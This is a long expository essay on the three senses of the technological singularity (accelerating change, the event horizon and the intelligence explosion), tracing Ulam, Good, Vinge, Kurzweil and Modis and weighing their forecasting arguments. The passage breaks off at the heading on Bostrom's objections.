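# Three meanings of "singularity": accelerating change, the limit of prediction and the intelligence explosion

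## How one word came to carry several claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, and machine intelligence in particular, changes human life so deeply that the past is no longer a useful guide to the future. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), futurists and science-fiction authors have used the phrase since the 1980s, usually as "the Singularity", but have never quite agreed on what it means. A glossary page on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, lists several meanings. At one end is simply a time of very fast change, and at the other is the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours. Either could happen without the other, since steam engines or vaccines could bring rapid change without any new kind of mind, and a greater-than-human mind might stay in a laboratory for years without changing much outside it.

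Short definitions of "singularity" tend to hide the differences between its meanings. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry describes a point when human technology, including superintelligent AI, accelerates "off the map" into unpredictable regions. This definition combines three claims: that progress speeds up, that minds better than ours arrive, and that prediction fails. A person could accept any one of these and reject the other two. They came to share one word largely by historical accident.

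### An obituary and an explosion

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who created game theory and did early work on computing, died in February 1957. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend of twenty-five years, wrote a long tribute, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. On its fifth page, Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live. This seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

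That one sentence is the whole passage, and its subject is progress in general. It follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might some day lose interest in abstract science. It doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent his last working years on a theory of automata and Ulam discusses that work elsewhere in the tribute.

The wording may not even be von Neumann's. Ulam puts the preceding remark in quotation marks but not this one. A page later he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a term from the same branch of mathematics as "essential singularity", so Ulam evidently liked such figures of speech. Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, in sending him a first draft on 30 December 1957, that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.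 The sentence is decent evidence that von Neumann thought accelerating progress was leading to some kind of break, but poor evidence for anything more exact.

The second idea came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, who did not use the word "singularity" for it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, lists two earlier sources. In a 1951 text, the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. In a 1959 paper, Good had already described the mechanism he named six years later.

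Good's argument is the easiest way to explain two terms used throughout later writing. *Superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *Recursive self-improvement* happens when a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. A program that gets better at chess through practice does not meet this definition, because it does not get better at improving programs and then use that gain in the next round. In Good's account, the machine could improve recursively by designing a successor or, to avoid being replaced, by acquiring new equipment and gradually improving itself "out of all recognition".

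The two terms are easy to confuse because Good expected the process to produce the result, but either could occur without the other. A self-improving system might stop improving well short of superintelligence, and human engineers might build a superintelligence themselves, without a self-improvement loop.

### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge, who connected the word to the idea of superhuman minds, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he first used the term in this sense on a 1982 panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. The idea appeared earlier in his fiction. "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), his first story to sell in the United States, is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence by technology, and it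 ends with a hint of what might happen if people used technology to raise their own intelligence.

Vinge put the word into print in January 1983, in an opinion piece of about 900 words for the popular magazine *Omni*. He calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" on his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists the piece as its earliest citation and reprints the central passage. In that passage, Vinge writes that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then have reached a kind of singularity, a change as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

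Vinge goes on to say in the passage that the coming change already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he thought, needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. As a novelist, Vinge faced this problem himself and found other ways round it. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters pass the crucial period in suspended animation and the great event happens offstage.

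Ulam's sentence and Vinge's *Omni* piece both describe a coming break after which life would not resemble what people had known. In Ulam's report the break comes from the pace of technology, while Vinge attributes it to a new kind of mind. Vinge explained how such a mind would limit prediction in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes. He said that once the creative impetus no longer came from people, the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable" to them.

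### The 1993 essay

Ten years after *Omni*, Vinge presented the idea at full length at a symposium in Ohio that NASA co-sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The essay contains all three claims that later writers had to separate.

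Vinge's paper opens with acceleration, which he calls the central feature of the twentieth century. He then lists four routes to a greater-than-human mind: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved remarkably steadily for decades, and Vinge bases his forecast mostly on that trend. He also repeats a jibe from the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and responds that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

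This method extends a trend until it crosses a threshold and takes the year as its forecast, but the threshold is uncertain. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, where participants argued about how much raw computing power a brain has. Some put the largest machines of the day within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years off. A third group suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, a thousandfold gap would take about twenty years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about sixty-six, so the date would be very uncertain even if growth were perfectly steady. Vinge also thought that if the gap was as large as the third group suspected,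 the curves might flatten before anyone closed it, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design.

The claim about prediction enters where Vinge justifies the name. He thinks it fair to call the event a singularity because people will have to throw out their existing models there, and "a new reality rules". The science-fiction writers return, now facing "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, and now even an empire confined to one solar system seemed to belong to the post-human era. As for what happens a month or two after the event, or a day or two, Vinge says that he has only analogies to offer, the best being the rise of humankind among the animals. (He does not stop at the wall, though. The last part of the essay describes minds that communicate at enormous bandwidth and that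 can copy and merge parts of themselves.)

Vinge also describes a runaway. He argues that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that nothing prevents this progress from including the creation of still more intelligent beings on a still shorter time scale. He quotes Good's passage at length and credits it with capturing "the essence of the runaway", but complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

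In the same essay, Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak version, and that the strong version was a better guide to the world after his Singularity.

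Vinge combines these claims well. He uses the hardware trend to estimate when a superhuman mind will appear, expects runaway self-improvement to make the change sudden, and concludes that people living before it cannot predict what follows. Because the claims read as one argument, readers can easily miss that each could fail separately. The biological route to a smarter mind does not depend on the hardware trend, so a stall in that trend would undermine the dates without ruling out the event. And a single superhuman mind that never managed to improve itself might still be very hard to predict.

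Vinge's essay describes two things as the essence of the Singularity, superhuman intelligence and the runaway that follows from it, but does not describe acceleration or unpredictability that way. Discussing Ulam's obituary, Vinge says that von Neumann even used the term singularity (an overstatement, since the wording may be Ulam's) but seems to have had normal progress in mind, whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he adds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Some pages later, he describes a future in which hardware progress levels off and no superhuman intelligence emerges, and there he refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

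### The word drifts

Other people had begun to stretch the word's meaning before that essay. In April 1989 the magazine *Analog* printed Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", where Singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms everybody. The lines quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction don't mention superhuman minds, so they are closer to Ulam's report than to Vinge's piece in *Omni*. They credit the idea to Vinge but treat his name as two people, calling it the vision of "Vernor and Vinge".

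The dictionary's next citations use the word differently. In 1994 *Science Fiction Eye* made fun of excitable people who had caught the Singularity like an illness and now thought it pointless to work in microelectronics. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), in a passage about the danger of AI that can improve itself, includes a vow that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (1997) predicts an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, or maybe 2030. These few quotations, which volunteers collected to illustrate the word, show that each sense was in use but not how common it was.

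Vinge probably contributed to this drift in meaning by the way he presented the idea. When he spoke to a computing society in San Diego in February 1995, he began with the exponential gains in hardware, according to Broderick (2001) in *Excerpts from The Spike*. Ten years later, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) again started from growth curves and asked what the "killer app" would be if they continued for a few more decades. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond the human, but an audience that heard about the curves first could easily have concluded that growth was his main point.

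In 1998 the idea still carried Vinge's name. The economist Robin Hanson invited several dozen people to debate it, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and presented the results in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). The idea became less clearly Vinge's in 2005, when the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose theme is the steady acceleration of technology, published *The Singularity Is Near*. Introducing an interview with Vinge, the magazine Reason called the Singularity a vision of "rapidly accelerating progress" and pointed to Kurzweil's popular book. But Vinge's own words in the same passage describe creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and events as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

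By April 2011 the word had become associated with Kurzweil but kept much of its earlier meaning. That month the *New Yorker* wrote of what Kurzweil "calls 'the Singularity'", in a sentence that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints. A reader might infer that Kurzweil coined the term, though the sentence does not quite say so. The magazine defined the word as the moment when artificial intelligence matches or overtakes humankind, which is closer to Vinge's event than to any theory of smooth acceleration.

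### Was unpredictability the original meaning?

In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, sorted the uses of "singularity" into three schools of thought and gave them the names that many people still use: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that the original meaning was the event horizon thesis of Vinge, "who coined the word".

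Vinge's explanations of the name support this. All three appeal to the difficulty of knowing what comes after the event, though they vary in strength. In *Singular Visionary*, the interview with Kelly (1995), Vinge said he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Eight years later, he told Blaschke that the world afterwards is intrinsically unknowable to people on this side of it. In the 2005 talk, he compared the event to the places in mathematics where some regularity breaks down and those in physics where the rules change, and described what lies beyond as only "less knowable" than what came before.

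Vinge, however, kept his reason for the name separate from the thing it named. The vision he described to Kelly was "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small further step to machines that are smarter, and "that's it". He brought in unknowability afterwards, to explain the label. In *Omni*, too, he introduced the greater intelligences before the black hole. If somebody showed that the world after superintelligence would be fairly predictable, Vinge's word would be a poor choice, but his forecast that such minds are coming would not be affected.

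Yudkowsky's statement therefore holds up if the event horizon thesis includes its cause, since in his version too smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future strange. Shortening it to "the Singularity originally meant unpredictability" is misleading, because Ulam's sentence could also fit that description and Vinge said repeatedly that von Neumann's notion was different from his own. "Coined" is also slightly inaccurate, because Ulam used the word in print twenty-five years before *Omni*. Vinge attributed the singularity to a new cause, and he may have done so independently, since he recalled in *Locus* that he looked into precursors when he wrote the NASA essay, a decade after the panel.

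Under Yudkowsky's names, the three claims are these:

- **Accelerating change:** technological progress feeds on itself and so speeds up, in the strong form along curves smooth enough to put dates on future inventions.
- **The event horizon thesis:** once smarter-than-human minds exist, the future becomes much harder for us to predict, and in the strong form impossible.
- **The intelligence explosion:** minds able to design better minds start a feedback loop that ends in superintelligence.

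## The claim that technological change keeps accelerating

Accelerating change is the claim closest to Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, and its modest form is easy to accept. In the 2007 post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first published, Yudkowsky calls this modest form the core claim. It holds that people expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past decades did, which is too little if change feeds on itself. The strong claim puts dates on future inventions, typically by assuming exponential growth, in which a quantity always takes the same time to double. One can accept the core claim without predicting any dates.

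Yudkowsky names Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates. Smart argues from physics. According to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Smart sees the Singularity as the inevitable result of "MEST compression" (matter, energy, space and time). Roughly, each new stage of technology does its work with less of all four. Kurzweil bases his own version on growth rates and gives numbers that other people can check.

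### A century of progress in twenty-five years

A Nobel laureate once told a panel that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, recalls replying that a hundred years was about right, at today's rate of progress. But the rate doubles every decade, he said, so a century's worth of progress would take only twenty-five years. The sum works if each decade gets credit for the rate it ends with: ten years at double today's rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make a hundred. On the same basis, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (If the rate rises smoothly instead, the two figures are about thirty years and 15,000, which hardly changes the argument.)

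Kurzweil thinks even sophisticated forecasters miss the acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years without the public noticing. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew at the same rate from 20 million to 80 million nodes.

Kurzweil's best example is probably the human genome. He says that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. If output doubles every year from that starting point, fourteen years are enough, and the project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

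Genome sequencing has an obvious unit of measurement, but "progress" in general doesn't. Kurzweil measures progress by the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes of method. The core claim can hold even if the unit is vague, but the strong claim needs a clear one, because nobody can date a threshold on a curve without knowing what the curve measures.

### The law of accelerating returns

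Kurzweil's explanation for the acceleration, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, has three parts. The first is that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short contributions, he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now design them on computers that work out many of the details automatically.

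As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself goes up. The computer industry was a handful of projects in the 1940s, and by 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year and correspondingly large research budgets.

Kurzweil also addresses the objection that nothing grows exponentially forever. He agrees that no single method does. Progress with each method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then levelling off as the method runs out of potential. Engineers then move to a new method, he argues, and overall growth continues. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, is one such S-curve, and in 2001 Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines, going back to the equipment used in the 1890 US census. Growth had continued through five successive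 technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. It had also sped up, with the doubling time falling from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2000.

The first two parts explain why growth speeds up while a method lasts. Whether it keeps speeding up afterwards depends on a successor being ready, and the evidence that one will be is computing's respectable record of four successful handovers. Kurzweil adds that technology is unlike a population of rabbits that runs out of grass, because its main resources are its own growing stock of methods and the endless variety of human ingenuity and markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a limit, but places it a couple of centuries away. However, the law doesn't specify how long a handover takes. A ten-year gap between two methods would be consistent with the core claim, but would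 make every forecast that spans it wrong.

### Knowledge and speed

Kurzweil also wrote the law as a small mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He makes two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *aW*.
- Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power: d*W*/d*t* = *bV*.

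Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *abW*. Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge that already exists, so its growth is exponential. If *ab* is 0.35 per year, both quantities double about every two years.

This version has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time in Kurzweil's data was shrinking. He therefore added a third quantity, *N*, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*, so the growth rate at any moment is *abN*, which rises with spending. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. In the formula he fitted to the twentieth century, $1,000 buys one calculation every twenty-eight hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years to a little over one year.

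In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the assumption that spending on computers follows a fixed timetable of its own. Knowledge makes an economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. If spending rises with knowledge, even weakly, the equations give growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does, rather than a double exponential.

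The objection shows that Kurzweil's model is inconsistent with his own law. He says that better returns attract more investment, but he models investment as if it didn't depend on returns. Correcting the model makes the curve steeper, so the objection doesn't support the view that he overestimates the pace. It does make his dates less precise, because they depend on a modelling choice that he doesn't justify.

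Kurzweil had considered faster growth in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes. He thought it hard to justify theoretically, and he found infinite information unlikely enough to rule it out for the time being. Sandberg answers this kind of reasoning by arguing that a formula can describe growth accurately for a long time and still fail near the date when it gives infinity. If so, the absurd result shows that the formula fails at some point, but it doesn't show which formula is right today.

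### What happens in 2045

Kurzweil defines the Singularity in his 2005 book as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He says that growth stays finite and that the curve has no break, and that it will look vertical only to people who have not enhanced their minds. However, Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, calls the Singularity an "event" in one sentence and a "future period" two sentences later, and the latter fits his theory better.

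Kurzweil predicts that a machine will first match a human mind in 2029 and that the singularity will follow in 2045. In an interview about the book, he says that he set 2045 as the date of "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", when the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he later described the singularity as the point when people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

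The billion comes from a hardware calculation, which the research project AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will roughly match all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so the same trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much computing as all human brains perform.

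The best argument for trusting such a date is that, with exponential growth, mistakes about the starting point have little effect on it. If computing power doubles every year, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand makes the predicted date only ten years too early. Mistakes about the growth rate matter much more, and the method gives no date at all for software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. He relies on brain research, which he also believes is growing exponentially, to supply the rest, a point he later debated with Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* objects that software breakthroughs follow no simple curve, citing the sudden success of neural networks around 2012.

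Nothing on the curve itself marks 2045, either. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee of the curve", where slow growth turns explosive. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis replies that exponential curves have no knees. The apparent bend moves when someone changes the scale of the graph, and it disappears on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor (Modis 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). Kurzweil therefore has to choose a threshold that the curve doesn't supply, and he chose the point when the machines made in a year would match a billion times all human brains combined. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the early 2030s, when a year's machines would already match all human brains, would not be disruptive enough.

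Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, and he says this will mark the Singularity. But he presents it as what his formula for continued acceleration predicts. In his account, unaided people would eventually be too slow to keep the trend going, so machines take over from them, much as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

### One set of milestones, two curves

If progress in general is accelerating, the major turning points of history should come closer together towards the present. Modis tried to measure this before Kurzweil's book appeared. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) uses thirteen lists of milestones from sources including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Together the lists cover events from the big bang to the internet, and their 302 entries fall into 28 clusters.

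To get a quantity from these dates, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a milestone followed by half the wait must have added twice the complexity.

Modis fitted the results with an exponential curve and with the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. A logistic curve is the S-curve that arises when growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. The logistic version fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and it put the fastest change in the history of the universe at about 1990.

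Kurzweil used the same material in 2005 to argue for continued acceleration. He plotted the age of each event against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, first for fifteen lists and then for Modis's 28 clusters. The points fell close to a straight line, and he argued that this trend did not depend on his choice of events, since many people had compiled the lists.

Sandberg reports that Modis gave a "spirited response" in 2006, attacking the independence of the data, Kurzweil's methods and the general assumption of acceleration. In the 2012 chapter, Modis acknowledges that only twelve of the fifteen lists, most of which he had gathered himself, were independent. Boyer had sent his list without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both relied heavily on the twelve independent lists, one of which came from an assignment that a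 biology professor had posted online for a class.

These admissions weaken Modis's argument as much as Kurzweil's. The two curves differ mainly in recent times, and only Modis's own list and Sagan's covered the twentieth century. Sagan's dates were too coarse to be much use there, so the choice between continued acceleration and an imminent slowdown depends largely on what Modis alone thought was important in the last hundred years.

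Kurzweil's chart cannot confirm the growth rate behind his forecasts. Life appeared about four billion years ago, and the next event on the chart came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about three decades before the book, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. In both cases, the wait is roughly half the time from the first event to the present. Waits that keep shrinking in this proportion reach zero at the present, whatever year someone draws the chart. A rate of progress that doubles every decade would produce a different pattern.

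Playing devil's advocate, Modis suggests that such a pattern might appear because people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years.

The two curves did at least make different predictions. The 2012 chapter gives these dates for the next milestones:

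| Milestone | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential dates bunch up because Modis fitted his curves to each milestone's number in the sequence rather than to calendar time. Each wait between milestones is a little under half the previous one, so the waits have a finite sum, and infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2023. This is much more extreme than the growth in Kurzweil's model, which stays finite at every date.

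In an update twenty years after the first article, Modis reported that an exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. That is good evidence against the exponential curve Modis drew, but weaker evidence against Kurzweil's.

The logistic forecast then also missed, by putting the next milestone too late. It had predicted 2038 in the first article and 2033 in the 2012 chapter, but Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023. The comparison is loose, because the recent work uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones that begins with the domestication of fire. On that list the last three gaps between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, and Modis expects the next milestone around 2050,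 about 27 years after the last. He calls the method a heuristic, which seems fair because it has no rule for what counts as a milestone. Someone who thought another development since 2023 was equally important would get a different curve.

Better lists might not settle the matter either. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the same series can resemble either the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity. Modis uses oil production in the United States to show how long the two can look alike. An exponential curve fitted the cumulative total well from 1859 to 1951, after which the total began to fall below the curve.

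Kurzweil and Modis agree that growth has a ceiling. Kurzweil thinks new methods will keep replacing exhausted ones until long after 2045. Modis thinks the whole chain of S-curves forms one larger S-curve, which is already near its middle.

### The singularity as an inflexion point

If Modis is right, "singularity" could still refer to the inflexion point in the middle of that larger curve, where change stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Sandberg lists this as a separate meaning of the term. Before Modis published, the FAQ of the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest.

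Yudkowsky complained that this was only a definition, with no premises and no consequences. That is a reasonable complaint about the FAQ, but Modis's version has both. Modis argues that because complexity has a limit, major breakthroughs will become rarer, and people born in the 1940s will have seen more change than anyone before or after them.

An inflexion point need not be an anticlimax. Sandberg considers a universe with a finite number of useful facts to discover, in which knowledge follows a logistic curve. The inflexion point would then fall within a historically very brief transition from almost no technology to nearly all possible technology. People living through this transition might find it hard to distinguish from Kurzweil's Singularity.

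Although Modis disagrees with Kurzweil, he too fits a smooth curve to history and reads future dates off it. Those dates depend heavily on the data he uses. When he applied his method to Richard Coren's list of thirteen evolutionary transitions, change peaked around 1860. His own clusters put the peak at about 1990, and the list in his 2026 article puts it in the early twenty-first century. Sandberg cites a similar exercise by D. J. LePoire that covers only physics and has a midpoint in 1925.

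## The claim that prediction fails beyond smarter-than-human minds

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about the shape of the curve, but both continue it past the arrival of powerful AI. People who accept the event horizon thesis think this is a mistake. Human minds produced all the progress that the curves record, so the curves may not apply once other minds produce it.

As Yudkowsky presents it, the argument has three premises:

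1. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far.
2. Technology will soon produce minds greater than ours, and those minds will drive what follows.
3. To know what a greater mind will do, you would have to be at least that intelligent yourself.

If all three premises are true, nobody alive today can know what happens after such minds appear. Without the last premise, the argument supports only Yudkowsky's core claim, that the future will be much weirder than most science fiction, and not the strong claim that it is "absolutely unpredictable". Most of the objections target that premise.

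Vinge came to the idea through writing fiction. He never wrote the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried a similar story. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that nobody could write such a story. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI, reprints Vinge's account. Campbell's reason was presumably that a novelist has to supply what a superhuman character says and does, and a novelist who could do that would be superhuman too.

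### Predicting every move

Chess is the clearest example of the third premise. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, programmers who want a program to play superhuman chess must therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

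In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns this into a short proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

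This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but it doesn't rule out much else. Someone who foresaw nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves could still lose because of the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts this and says his result leaves room for better-than-random predictions. The argument also fails where people can already play perfectly, as in noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. This is why Arbital limits the principle to more complicated domains.

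A reader's comment under the Arbital article argues that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and arrive at its exact moves. The commenter admits that this would take far too long to be useful, but it suggests that people lack the time to follow Deep Blue rather than the ability. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, quotes a similar complaint from Damien Sullivan, who could believe in minds too fast for us but not in minds we can't understand at all. Sullivan thought it a bit incoherent to expect incomprehensible minds from AI in particular. The case for AI relies on the idea that all general-purpose computers can perform the same computations, given enough time and memory, so it is odd to assume that AI will do something beyond computation.

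Sullivan's point counts against the idea that a future superintelligence is unknowable in principle, but it does little to help anyone predict what such a mind will do. Nobody has its program to work through, and an answer that arrives ten thousand years late is useless to a forecaster.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Unknowable" can mean several things here, and people often slide from one to another:

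- We do not know what will happen. This is ordinary ignorance, and further study might reduce it.
- We cannot know what will happen. However hard people study the question, they will get nowhere unless they first become more intelligent.
- What happens will be less understandable than past advances were. This is a comparison, and it could be true even if we knew a good deal.

A single well-founded prediction would refute the claim that we cannot know anything about the future beyond smarter-than-human minds, but not the claim that this future is harder to predict. The distinction also matters for planning. People save for retirement and build flood defences without knowing the future, but if they could know nothing about it, they would have no basis for preferring one plan to another.

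Vinge's best-known comparison belongs with "cannot know". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) repeats that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He adds that this, almost by definition, makes long-term thinking impractical in such a future. Because he was speaking in a seminar series about long-term thinking, he spent most of the talk on futures in which the Singularity does not happen.

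A flatworm hasn't just failed to guess which opera is on tonight. It has no idea that there is such a thing as opera. A message to the Extropians' mailing list in July 1998 drew the same distinction. People in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, and people in 1898 did no better with 1998. That is normal, and the writer thought that Vinge was worried about something else, "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". (Even in the eighteenth century, the message points out, Benjamin Franklin had thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead in the hope of reviving them.)

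The flatworm example is weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, flatworms can't imagine anything. Their inability to understand opera therefore doesn't show much about how a mind that can reason in general terms would cope with a smarter one. Hanson made this objection to an earlier version of the example that used goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, which people are capable of.

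### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge answered Hanson and the other critics in September 1998, in the discussion that Hanson had organised. His replies are his most careful statement of this part of his view. He summarised his idea in two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He used the same words in a message that Hanson forwarded to the mailing list on 16 September.

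The comparison is the mildest of the claims that go beyond ordinary ignorance, and Vinge called it "still very credible". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in some general way, though perhaps slowly. But his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, for reasons that depended partly on an analogy between superhuman minds and distributed computer systems, and he apologised for relying on such assumptions.

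He also described a superhuman mind that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a greater one. The self-aware part that made decisions might be no deeper than a person, but it would draw on unconscious processes that coordinated vast amounts of information. From outside, it would look like somebody with extraordinarily good intuition.

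On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object to the new wording and turned to timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to envision over a billion years. Vinge's radical claim, he said, was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

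The agreement didn't last in Vinge's public remarks. He told Blaschke in 2003 that the world after the event was intrinsically unknowable, and he gave the flatworm talk four years later. Readers can therefore quote him in support of either version, and the more dramatic one is easier to remember.

The 1998 wording also shifts the subject slightly, from prediction to understanding. The two often go together, but a sailor with a printed table can predict the tides without understanding them, and meteorologists understand storms quite well but can't predict where one will be in two months. Similarly, people might not understand most of what happens in a world full of superhuman minds but still be able to predict a few important things about it.

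### Bostrom's two objections

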